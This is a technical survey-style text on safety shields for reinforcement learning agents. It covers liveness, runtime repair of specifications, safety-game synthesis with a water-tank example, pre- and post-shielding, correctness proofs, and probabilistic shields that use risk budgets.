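A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, as in F goal. It has no bad prefix, because a robot that has wandered for a million steps may still reach the goal on the next one. A shield that acts only after a breach would therefore never intervene. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the rules that a monitor can enforce by watching a program run, and Basin (2012) summarises the result as covering only safety properties. Schneider's monitors can only stop the program, whereas a shield can also replace actions. It could therefore steer the robot to the goal, but the rule does not specify when it should take over.

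*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) points out that liveness has no single most permissive strategy. A shield can enforce safety by allowing every action that keeps the system safe, but a liveness rule only requires the robot to reach its goal eventually, so the robot may wait one step or a thousand before heading there. A shield that allowed all these strategies would have to allow waiting at every step, and so would also allow the robot to wait forever.

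Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For "The robot reaches the charger within 20 steps", any 20 steps without reaching the charger form a bad prefix, and the automaton only has to count to 20 to detect it. But a shield can enforce the deadline only if the robot can meet it whatever the environment does. If people can block the corridor for 30 steps, no shield can guarantee that the robot arrives in time.

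If a goal has no deadline, the designer may need to assume something about the environment. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must eventually clear high water but must not run after the sensors detect methane. If the methane could stay forever, no controller would succeed. They therefore assume GF(¬methane ∧ X¬methane), which means that two consecutive methane-free steps, enough time to pump the water out, occur infinitely often. No finite observation can refute this assumption, so the monitoring software can only warn that such a gap has not appeared for a long time. Even with the assumption, their shield only blocks actions that would make the goal unachievable, so the agent may still postpone it forever.

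Anand and colleagues enforce liveness by changing the probabilities of a trained policy's actions. Their method needs a map of which states can follow which, but not the transition probabilities. It uses this map to compute a strategy template, which is a set of local obligations. For example, a robot that keeps returning to a junction might be required to turn towards the charger sometimes. The shield makes the actions that meet these obligations more probable, and an adjustable parameter sets by how much. Anand and colleagues prove that with a weak setting the expected reward can come arbitrarily close to that of the unshielded policy, provided the robot can travel between any two states from which it can meet its obligations. The liveness guarantee sets no deadline, though, so a low battery calls for a stronger setting.

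### Wrong rules and failed assumptions

A shield enforces the rule as written, even if the engineer made a mistake. For example, an engineer might translate "when the valve opens, it stays open for three steps" as G(open → (X open ∧ XX open)). This formula applies again at every step when the valve is open, so the valve can never close once it opens. If the specification also forbids the tank from overflowing or running dry, the software will report that no controller can satisfy all the rules. Without those level rules, the software will find no contradiction, and the shield will hold the valve open forever.

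A rule can also be sensible at design time and fail later because the environment changes. The original rules for the mine pump are

G(high water → X pump on) and G(methane → X pump off),

together with the assumption that high water and methane never occur at the same time. If they do, one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so the shield is in a stuck state. Georgescu and colleagues repair such specifications automatically while the system is in use:

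1. A checker detects that an observation contradicts an assumption, and the system pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool produces an example of how the environment can force a breach. The learning program uses such examples to weaken the guarantees until a controller can meet them.

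For the pump, the first rule becomes G((high water ∧ ¬methane) → X pump on). Weakening the methane rule would also have removed the conflict, and the logic does not determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the water rule because running the pump when methane is present could cause an explosion.

They trained DQN agents for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held, then tested them in conditions where it could fail. The reward subtracts penalties for switching, electricity and high water, so values closer to zero are better.

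| Controller | Test reward | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with a shield repaired during use | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

Success here means satisfying the repaired rules. In stuck states, the original shield passed the agent's action through, so nothing stopped the agent from pumping in methane. Repairing the rules reduced reward only slightly, and the learning agent did much better than a fixed controller that follows the same rules but ignores electricity prices. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty satisfied the rules in training but had a success rate of only 1% in testing.

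The second experiment used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumed each step under water uses one unit of oxygen. In the test, consumption doubled once the supply fell to 48 of 64 units. The original shield then failed in essentially every episode, while the repaired shield always kept the submarine supplied with oxygen. The repaired shield's average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield built with the correct rate from the start, but the standard errors of 20 and 14 are too large to tell the two apart. In the published example, the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped two of the goals for rescuing divers.

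The test left just enough oxygen for a repair to work. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step from a maximum depth of 92, so it can surface in 23 steps, which uses 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. If consumption had doubled with 24 units left, the original shield could have allowed the submarine to be at the bottom at that moment, without enough oxygen to surface. The only possible repair would then have been to weaken the oxygen rule. The soundness proof would still apply, because it guarantees only that the new shield enforces the new rules.

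### Rules that change during use

A rule may need to change even if it was written correctly, for example when a tool starts to require a supervisor's approval. The change is easy if the rule needs no look-ahead. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth propose storing such rules in an editable database outside the neural network, so that an edit changes the mask at the next step without retraining. The paper reports no experiments. It warns that the agent may perform poorly if it has little experience with the actions still allowed, and that even a correct edit may have no effect if its symbols do not match what the agent can observe.

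Rules that need look-ahead are harder to change, because changing them means recomputing their consequences. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that sees obstacles only within a square around it, so the places it must avoid change as it moves. On the coarsest of the paper's three grids, the square has 400 cells, any combination of which may contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for each combination would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations.

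Their method instead prepares one shield per cell. During use, it selects the shields for the cells containing obstacles and allows only the actions that all of them allow. This can create dead ends, for instance where one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The method removes the dead ends and any actions that might lead to them, repeating until none remain.

Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 for the finest. In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, combining the prepared shields was up to five times as fast as computing a new one from scratch. Combining them still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, which is often too slow for a robot that, like the simulated one, chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds.

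Switching shields is also risky, because an action that is safe under the old shield may lead to a state from which the new one has no safe action. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the visible square as an obstacle and keep the old shield in use until the new one covers the robot's current state. If the obstacles do not move, the robot always has a safe action, but in some simulations it got stuck.

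## Computing a shield that rules out every violation

Alshiekh and colleagues detect unsafe actions several steps before the damage. They combine the rule automaton with a coarse model of the environment and treat the combination as a game against an opponent who controls everything except the agent. They then work backwards from the violations to find the states in which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding one.

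### A coarse model of the environment

The engineer first decides which features of the environment matter for the rule. A function then maps each state to a label that contains only those features. For a water tank, the label can be the water level, rounded down to a whole litre. The model of the environment is an automaton that reads pairs of actions and labels. It has to accept every sequence of pairs that the real environment can produce, but it may also accept sequences that never occur.

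Such a model needs no probabilities or rewards. It can have a finite number of states even if the real environment has infinitely many, and it can omit anything irrelevant to the rule. In the tank example, a heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody has measured. The agent has to learn this relationship to save energy, but the shield's model can omit it.

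Water flows out of the tank at 0 to 1 litre per second. It flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. In one second, the level therefore changes by 0 to +2 litres with the valve open and by −1 to 0 litres with it closed. The model of the tank has 100 states, one for each whole litre from 0 to 99, and its transitions allow exactly these changes.

### The game against the environment

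The next step is to form the product of the model and the rule automaton. Each state of the product pairs a model state with a rule automaton state, for example "the level is 50" and "the valve has been open for two seconds". Both automata read the same action and label, so they advance together. If the rule automaton reaches its error state, the agent has broken the rule.

The product defines a two-player game between the agent and the environment. In the version that Alechina and Logan teach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, the agent acts first in each round, and the environment responds with any label that the model allows. The agent wins if the game never reaches the error state, however long it lasts. The computation treats the environment as an opponent, even though real water pipes are not malicious, because a strategy that succeeds against every possible response also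 succeeds against the responses that actually occur.

A state is dangerous if the opponent can force a violation from it, whatever the agent does. The remaining states form the winning region W. A state belongs to W if it is not itself a violation and the agent has at least one action after which every possible next state is also in W:

W = {s safe : some action a has all its possible next states in W}.

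W appears on both sides of this equation, which can have several solutions, always including the empty set. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) defines the safe set as the largest solution, which leaves the agent the most freedom.

### Working backwards from the violations

The following algorithm finds the largest solution by collecting the dangerous states in a set D:

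1. Put every state that violates the rule into D.
2. Go through the states outside D. Mark a state if each of its actions has at least one possible next state in D.
3. Add the marked states to D.
4. If D has grown, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop. The states outside D are the winning region W.
5. In each state of W, allow exactly those actions whose possible next states are all in W.

The loop always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one state and the number of states is finite.

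As an example, a cleaning robot moves between five places near a staircase. The floor is smooth, so some actions have two possible results.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | Dock |
| Dock | leave | Hall |
| Hall | return | Dock |
| Hall | go on | Landing |
| Landing | turn back | Hall |
| Landing | take the shortcut | Dock or Ramp |
| Ramp | go on | Ledge |
| Ramp | turn back | Landing or Ledge |
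| Ledge | go on | Stairs |
| Ledge | turn back | Ramp or Stairs |

Falling down the stairs is the violation, so D starts as {Stairs}.

- **Round 1.** On the ledge, both actions can end on the stairs, so Ledge joins D. Every other state has an action that cannot lead to the stairs in one step.
- **Round 2.** On the ramp, going on leads to the ledge and turning back may slide the robot there. Ramp joins D.
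- **Round 3.** On the landing, the shortcut may lead to the ramp, but turning back leads safely to the hall. Landing stays outside D, as do Hall and Dock. Nothing has changed, so the algorithm stops.

The winning region is {Dock, Hall, Landing}. The shield allows every action in the dock and the hall, but on the landing it allows only "turn back". It blocks the shortcut even if the robot reaches the dock that way 99 times out of 100, because the robot could slip onto the ramp. The robot would not fall immediately, but from the ramp it could no longer be sure of avoiding a fall.

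*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) calls D the attractor of the bad states. After i rounds, D contains the states from which the opponent can force a violation within i steps. Rescanning every state in each round does unnecessary work. The standard algorithm, which *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes as well known, takes time linear in the size of the game. A program can achieve this by counting each state's remaining safe actions. When a state joins D, the program looks up only the actions that can lead to it, which are no longer safe, and another state joins D when its count reaches zero.

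The size of the game is a bigger obstacle than the search, because a long formula can produce a very large rule automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues tested short rules and computed a shield in less than a second for the tank and less than seven seconds for a maze like the one in *Pac-Man*. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer's software is more convenient, but it stores every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

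### The water tank

The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the six states of the valve automaton (O1 to O3 for open, C1 to C3 for closed) with the 100 water levels, which gives 600 states. They add one error state for all violations and one "paradise" state, where the agent has won, for all cases in which the environment departs from the model, so the game has 602 states.

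The rule automaton treats a level below 1 as running dry and a level above 99 as an overflow. For levels from 1 to 99, the backward computation is short enough to do by hand:

- **Round 1** finds six dangerous states. In O1 and O2 the valve has to stay open, so a level of 98 or 99 may rise to 100 or more. In C1 and C2 it has to stay closed, so a level of 1 may fall to 0.
- **Round 2** finds three more. O1 at level 96 or 97 may lead to O2 at 98 or 99, and C1 at level 2 may lead to C2 at 1.
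- **Round 3** finds none.

Only nine of these 594 states are dangerous, but avoiding them restricts the valve at both ends of the tank:

| Valve | Water level | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 or 2 seconds | any | keep open |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 1–3 | keep open |
| | 4–97 | keep open, close |
| | 98–99 | close |
| Closed for 1 or 2 seconds | any | keep closed |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 1 | open |
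| | 2–93 | keep closed, open |
| | 94–99 | keep closed |

The limit of 93 comes from the three-second rule. Once the valve opens, up to 2 litres per second can flow in for three seconds while nothing flows out. From level 93 this leads to 99 at most, but from 94 it can lead to 100. Closing the valve at level 3 could empty the tank before the rule allows the valve to open again, so the shield allows closing only at level 4 or above. The computation derived both limits from the rule and the flow rates that the engineer supplied.

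Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents to save energy in a simulated tank, a task with several local optima. Agents with and without the shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones needed far fewer episodes.

### Pre-shielding and post-shielding

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions, which the learning algorithm uses as an action mask. A post-shield lets the agent choose from all actions and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

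| | Pre-shielding | Post-shielding |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees before choosing | the state and the safe actions | the state and all actions |
| Learning algorithm | must accept a mask | any, or a finished policy |
| Who chooses the executed action | the agent | the agent, or the shield if the choice was unsafe |
| Which action gets the reward | the chosen one, which is also the executed one | the designer has to decide |
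| Shield needed after training | yes | yes |

A post-shield needs a way to choose the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary but fixed safe action. Pranger and Könighofer list other options, such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value.

It also raises the question of what the agent should learn from a replaced action. If the robot on the landing proposes the shortcut and the shield makes it turn back, the reward that follows is a result of turning back. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends crediting the reward to the executed action, and Bista gives the same advice for training a critic. For the proposed action, Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options:

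- **A penalty.** The agent records a negative reward for the shortcut and learns to avoid it without ever having slipped.
- **The same reward.** The agent records the reward from turning back for the shortcut too. The two proposals then look equally good, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing the shortcut. With the shield in place this does no harm.

Crediting the executed action works for Q-learning, which can learn from any action, even one the agent did not choose. It causes errors in a plain policy-gradient update, which assumes that the actions come from the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent proposes the shortcut with a probability of 0.7 and turning back with 0.3. The robot turns back every time, and the return is −1. Crediting "turn back" with −1 lowers its logit and raises that of the shortcut, so the agent proposes the blocked shortcut more and more often. If the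 update credits the proposed action instead, the shield counts as part of the environment. The changes then cancel out on average, which is correct because both proposals have the same result. A critic that subtracts the expected return reduces the error, but designers who use PPO should still record the proposed action and its probability.

The agent can also rank several actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one, and chooses a different action only if all the ranked ones are unsafe. With a list of three, the agent can update its policy for up to four actions after a single step. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a 15×9 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for replaced ones found the best path. The others settled on longer paths, though the runs lasted only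 100 episodes, so some of these agents may just have been slower to learn.

Direct comparisons of the two kinds of shield are hard to interpret because authors use the terms differently. Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shielding gave better results, but they added their "post-shield" only after training. Their agent therefore learned without any shield, and the corrections then disrupted a policy that had not been trained with them. The result is a good argument for training with the shield that will be used later, but it does not show that replacing actions during training is worse than masking them.

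Removing either kind of shield after training ends the guarantee. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, which studies agents that see only part of the state, reports that designers can phase out a shield gradually and keep the agent's better performance.

### Correctness

Alshiekh and colleagues prove three results about their shields. The most important is correctness, which means that the rule holds at every step whatever the agent does, and that the shield always leaves at least one action. The proof follows from the definition of the winning region, W. The game starts in W, and the shield allows only actions that keep it there. Every state in W has such an action, and no state in W violates the rule.

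If the starting state is not in W, no shield exists. The proof also assumes that the model covers everything the environment can do and that the shield reads the labels correctly.

The model of the tank is wrong if someone installs a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the valve to open at level 93, and the tank can overflow in the third second, at 102 litres. After one second, the level is 96. The model excludes such a rise, so the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, and the shield as constructed will never block anything again.

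Alechina and Logan call it a "debatable choice" to count such cases as safe. The choice is made because, if they counted as violations, the opponent could win at any time by making an impossible move, and the winning region would be empty. But a designer does not have to keep this convention when the system is running. The same transition can trigger an alarm and hand control to a simple emergency procedure, such as one that closes the valve.

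A wrong label can be harder to notice than a wrong model. If the sensor reads 4 litres too low, it reports 93 when the tank contains 97, and the shield allows an action that may raise the level to 103. The reported level still rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, as the model predicts, so no alarm goes off. The engineer can protect against this by including the sensor's error in the model, which lowers the limit for opening the valve to 89.

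### Minimal interference

The second result is that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model, no matter how carefully the agent acts afterwards. This rules out needlessly restrictive shields, such as one that keeps a robot off the stairs by blocking all movement.

To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an environment by giving equal probability to every response that the model allows. The shield blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation within finitely many steps. Each response the opponent needs has a positive probability, so the whole sequence does too. In the tank, opening the valve at level 94 causes an overflow only if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row. With equal probabilities for 0, 1 and 2, the chance of this is 1/27, or about 4%, so no shield that allows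 the action can guarantee safety in that environment.

The comparison is only with other environments that fit the same model, and the real one may be much less dangerous. If the level in the real tank never rises by more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve is safe up to level 96, and the shield blocks it unnecessarily at 94, 95 and 96. The guarantee of correctness still holds there. An engineer who adds possible behaviours to the model to be sure of correctness therefore gets a shield that blocks more actions, and removing behaviours to allow the agent more actions risks leaving out one that can occur in the real environment.

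The result also does not cover rewards. A post-shield interferes minimally if it replaces only unsafe actions, even if the replacement earns the least reward of all the safe actions.

### Convergence

The third result is that a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary Markov decision processes converges, with a shield, to the best policy that the shield permits. This holds because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state.

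This argument holds only if the agent sees the shield's state. Suppose the tank agent sees the water level and whether the valve is open, but not how long it has been open. At level 50, the action "close" sometimes closes the valve, and sometimes the post-shield replaces it with "keep open" because the valve opened only a second ago. The agent's Q-value for "close" becomes an average over both cases, weighted by how often it tries to close the valve too early. That frequency depends on the agent's changing policy, so the environment no longer looks like a fixed Markov decision process to the agent.

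Alshiekh and colleagues stress, as an advantage of post-shielding, that the agent need not know about the shield at all. That is true for safety and for a finished policy, but the convergence result does not cover an agent that learns without knowing the shield's state. The exception is when the rule concerns single states, such as "never hit a wall", and the current label also determines the state of the model.

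The shield, including how it chooses replacement actions, must also stay fixed during learning. Alshiekh and colleagues let it choose at random, but only with fixed probabilities for each situation. Pranger and Könighofer suggest, as one option, replacing an unsafe action with the safe action that has the highest Q-value. This breaks the condition because the replacement changes as the Q-values change. The agent may still converge, but the proof no longer applies. The same is true of a shield that becomes more permissive as the agent improves. If the shield eventually stops changing, tabular Q-learning can still converge, because its convergence does not depend on its starting values.

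The result has little practical importance for deep reinforcement learning. DQN and PPO with neural networks have no general guarantee of convergence even without a shield, so the result does not provide one for their shielded versions. The shield's correctness guarantee still applies, because it holds for any agent.

### The price of assuming the worst

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a worst-case shield on a delivery-drone task. The shield is computed from a model in which a second drone on the same grid is actively trying to collide with the agent's drone, so the guarantee holds however the second drone flies. Only the shielded agent avoided every collision. Averaged over five training runs with PPO, it also learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled from the start.

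Pranger and Könighofer report a similar experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal without being caught. Their shield, too, assumed that the pursuer could make the worst possible moves, although the pursuer followed a fixed patrol route. Despite this excessive caution, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the pursuer, and its reward stayed low.

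The usual objection to worst-case shields is that they are too cautious because they treat rare events the same as common ones. In the staircase example, the robot can visit the landing because it can always turn back. Suppose the engineer learns that, once in a million attempts, the robot slid onto the ramp while turning back on the landing. If the engineer adds this transition to the model, the landing also counts as unsafe, and the shield confines the robot to the dock and the hall.

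Another demonstration in the same article measured this drawback. A drone had to deliver a package past buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. The shield that tolerated no risk made the drone fly around a building. That drone earned less reward and learned more slowly than drones whose shields accepted a small risk and let them fly between the buildings.

Caution barely reduced the agent's performance in the games with a pursuer because the agent had other good routes to its goal. It reduces performance much more where every good route involves some risk, and sometimes it leaves no route at all. If the brakes or sensors in the model can fail at any moment, the opponent can force a violation from every state, so the winning region is empty. The engineer then has to relax the safety requirement or accept a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability.

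## Shields that limit the probability of harm

If the brakes in a model can fail at any moment, a zero-risk shield blocks every action. A probabilistic shield accounts for how likely each failure is and blocks an action only if the chance of harm is too high.

That chance has to cover a limited period. If the brakes fail once in a million steps and every failure does harm, the chance of harm is about 0.1% over 1,000 steps but more than 99.99% over 10 million. Over unlimited time it is 100% whatever the agent does, so any threshold below 100% would again block everything. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore counts only harm within a horizon of h steps, which can be the length of the mission, the expected life of a battery or the duration of an emergency procedure.

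### Computing the risk of an action

The risk r_h(s, a) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold λ. To compute it, a program also needs v_h(s), the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from state s:

r_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v_{h−1}(s′), summing over all next states s′,

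v_h(s) = min r_h(s, a) over all actions a, if s is safe, and 1 if s is unsafe.

With no steps left, v₀ is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. The program computes v₁ from v₀, then v₂ from v₁, and so on up to vₕ. The work grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

In the staircase example, suppose the engineer has measured how often the cleaning robot slips:

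- On the landing, the shortcut leads to the dock 90% of the time and to the ramp 10% of the time. Turning back always works.
- On the ramp, turning back leads to the landing 80% of the time and to the ledge 20% of the time. Going on leads to the ledge.
- On the ledge, turning back leads to the ramp half of the time and down the stairs the other half. Going on always leads down the stairs.

The dock, the hall and the landing have a lowest risk of 0, because the robot can always retreat from them. The other two places have these values:

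| Steps left | Ramp | Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

For example, a robot on the ramp with four steps left is safest turning back. It then has a 20% chance of sliding to the ledge with three steps left, where its risk is 0.55, so its risk on the ramp is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11.

The shortcut on the landing has a 10% chance of ending on the ramp with three steps left, so its risk over four steps is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The zero-risk shield blocked the shortcut, but a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it.

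### Absolute and relative thresholds

The same threshold of 0.05 blocks every action on the ramp, where even turning back has a risk of 0.11. The ramp is therefore a stuck state, and the robot can end up there because the shield allows the shortcut, which leads to the ramp one time in ten. A zero-risk shield never has this problem if the robot starts in the winning region.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid stuck states with a relative threshold. Their shield compares each action with the safest one in the same state and allows it if

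δ · r(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do. A δ of 0.5 allows up to twice the lowest risk.

The two rules treat the staircase very differently:

| Place | Action | Risk over 4 steps | Absolute, λ = 0.05 | Relative, δ = 0.5 |
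|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | turn back | 0 | allow | allow |
| Landing | shortcut | 0.01 | allow | block |
| Ramp | turn back | 0.11 | block | allow |
| Ramp | go on | 0.55 | block | block |
| Ledge | turn back | 0.55 | block | allow |
| Ledge | go on | 1 | block | allow |

The relative shield allows only actions that are at most twice as risky as the safest one available. It therefore blocks a shortcut with a 1% risk when another action has zero risk. On the ledge, it lets the robot drive straight down the stairs, because this is less than twice as risky as the alternative. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) argues that relative thresholds cannot guarantee safety for the whole run, since even the safest action in a state may be entirely unsafe.

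Pranger and Könighofer's rule is a sensible compromise. It blocks every action whose risk exceeds an absolute threshold and, if no action remains, allows the least risky one. Under this rule, the robot has to turn back on both the ramp and the ledge.

A finite horizon can also create stuck states that no threshold prevents. Suppose the robot enters a one-way slope that ends at the stairs six steps later. With a horizon of five steps, entering the slope appears to have no risk. One step later, the stairs are within the horizon and every action has a risk of 1. Scarbro and colleagues show that for any fixed horizon there are environments in which a shielded agent gets stuck almost certainly. A longer horizon can fix the problem in a particular environment, so it is useful to compute how often the agent would get stuck before deploying it.

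### How small risks add up

Even without stuck states, a threshold of 0.1 does not mean that the agent does harm in at most 10% of its runs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the chance of harm within four steps must not exceed 0.1. In each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which is risky enough that the agent may take it only once. Suppose B does harm with a probability of 0.08. If the agent has already taken B without harm, should the shield allow B again?

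The probabilistic shield defined above allows B at every step. After B, the agent could take A for the rest of the run, so the shield always calculates the risk of B as 0.08, which is below the threshold. But the agent does not have to take A afterwards. If it takes B four times, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 0.28, nearly three times the limit. The shield's advantage is that it needs no memory and little computation.

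The shield could also allow B once and then block it. This respects the limit, since using B twice would carry a risk of 0.15. However, the shield then has to track the agent's past actions, and it blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes policies based on this principle as conservative and hard to compute.

The shield could also forbid B altogether. This enforces the limit but stops the agent from taking a risk that the limit allows. A shield can also forbid too much, depending on how it judges actions. Jansen and colleagues consider judging each action as if the agent would behave as dangerously as possible afterwards. In this example, that rule blocks even A in the first step, because A followed by three uses of B has a risk of 0.22. The agent then has no allowed action, although it could have taken A four times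 without any risk.

Scarbro and colleagues work out how much risk can accumulate behind an absolute shield. If every allowed action has a risk of at most λ, the chance of harm within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

The proof uses the fact that an action with a risk of at most λ over the whole horizon also has a chance of at most λ of causing harm in the next step. The agent therefore survives each step with a probability of at least 1 − λ, and n steps with a probability of at least (1 − λ)ⁿ. Over 30 steps, the resulting upper bound on the probability of harm is about 0.26 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.96 for λ = 0.1. To guarantee a total risk of at most 10% over 30 steps, the engineer would need to set λ to about 0.0035.

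No tighter bound holds without further assumptions. Scarbro and colleagues give an example in which the agent reaches the bound exactly by repeating an action with a risk of λ. The bound does not depend on the shield's horizon h, so looking further ahead may make a particular system safer but does not improve the general guarantee.

The theorem assumes that the starting state has an allowed action and that the agent never reaches a stuck state. The staircase with λ = 0.05 fails the second condition because of the ramp. If a stuck robot can switch itself off without doing harm, the bound still holds, because it then adds no further risk. A drone in mid-air usually cannot do this. If the shield falls back on the least risky action instead, that action may have any risk up to 1, and the formula no longer applies.

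### A risk budget for the whole run

To limit the total, a shield has to keep account of the risk as the run proceeds. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a number to the state. They call it a safety level, and it works like a budget for the risk that the agent may still take. Their method requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety:

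1. For every state s, compute an upper bound β(s) on the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For unsafe states, β is 1.
2. Start the agent with a budget p, the limit for the whole run.
3. At each step, let the agent choose an action and a new budget for every state that may come next. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. No state may get a budget below its β.
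4. When the next state occurs, continue with the budget that the agent assigned to it.

In the example with actions A and B, the agent starts with a budget of 0.10. If it takes B, it has to assign a budget of 1 to the harmful outcome, which uses up 0.08 of the average and leaves 0.02 for the other outcome. That outcome has a probability of 0.92, so its budget is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.022, which is too little to take B again. If the agent takes A first, its budget stays at 0.10.

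The agent can also use nearly all of the remaining 0.022, because the shield allows random choices. The agent may take B with probability 0.27 and A otherwise, since 0.27 × 0.08 is just under 0.022. Its total risk is then almost exactly 0.10.

The rules for updating the budget guarantee that the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. The budget starts at p, never rises on average, and equals 1 whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state. If the probability of reaching an unsafe state were above p, the average budget would also have to be above p, which is impossible. The limit therefore applies to every policy the agent may try during training, including one it has not yet learned to improve.

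Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy with the shield earns as much as the best of all policies that respect the limit, including those that use the full history. If β is approximate, the return approaches this optimum as the approximation improves, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

The approximation must not be too low, but the usual calculation starts with a risk of 0 for all safe states and raises it step by step, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also lowers an overestimate until the two results nearly meet. They also require that in every state some action keeps the average β of the next states at or below the current β. The agent then always has an action within its budget, so the shield has no stuck states.

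They tested the method with PPO on six tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The hardest was a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost, more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps. A shield with a fixed threshold would need a λ of about 0.00001 to guarantee that limit. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on all six tasks. It also earned more reward than two methods that learn to satisfy constraints, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

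The shielded agent learned more slowly than unshielded PPO. The difference was slight except in two tasks where the agent had to get past a field of lava. Unshielded PPO immediately settled on the direct route, which is too dangerous under the 1% limit, while the shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way around. The shielded agent also has more to learn, because it must divide its budget as well as choose its actions, but it needed at most 100,000 steps on any task.

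### Why the agent has to divide the budget

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that a shield that tracks risk without changing the agent cannot be strictly safe and also leave every safe policy untouched. This is because the total risk depends on what the agent would have done in situations that did not occur.

Suppose a robot is sent left or right with equal probability, and the limit on the total probability of harm is 0.10. The robot goes left and proposes an action with a 0.15 risk of harm. The shield should not interfere if the robot would have taken no risk on the right, because the total is then 0.075, but it should interfere if the robot would have taken the same risk there, because the total is then 0.15. Once the robot has gone left, the shield cannot distinguish between these cases.

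*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* offers two compromises, both based on how much more risk the agent has taken so far than the safest policy would have. The optimistic shield intervenes only once this extra risk exceeds the threshold, so it gives up strict safety. The pessimistic shield allows the agent's choices only after the agent has acted safely enough, so it blocks some safe policies.

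The budget method avoids the problem because the agent must set a budget for each possible outcome before the outcome is known. It can assign 0.15 to the left and 0.05 to the right, which averages 0.10, and the shield then enforces both limits.

Another solution is to fix each step's share of the risk in advance. The shield in *RECREG* (2026) has a safe policy in reserve and a separate risk limit for each step. It allows the agent's action only if taking it and then following the safe policy keeps the risk within that step's limit. If the limits add up to at most ε, and the safe policy's risk from the start is also at most ε, the whole run has a risk of at most ε. This is easier to check than a budget that depends on the state. But in a run of unlimited length, the limits have to shrink. If they start at 0.05 and halve each time, the tenth is below 0.0001. An agent that took no risks early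 on also cannot save the unused risk for later.

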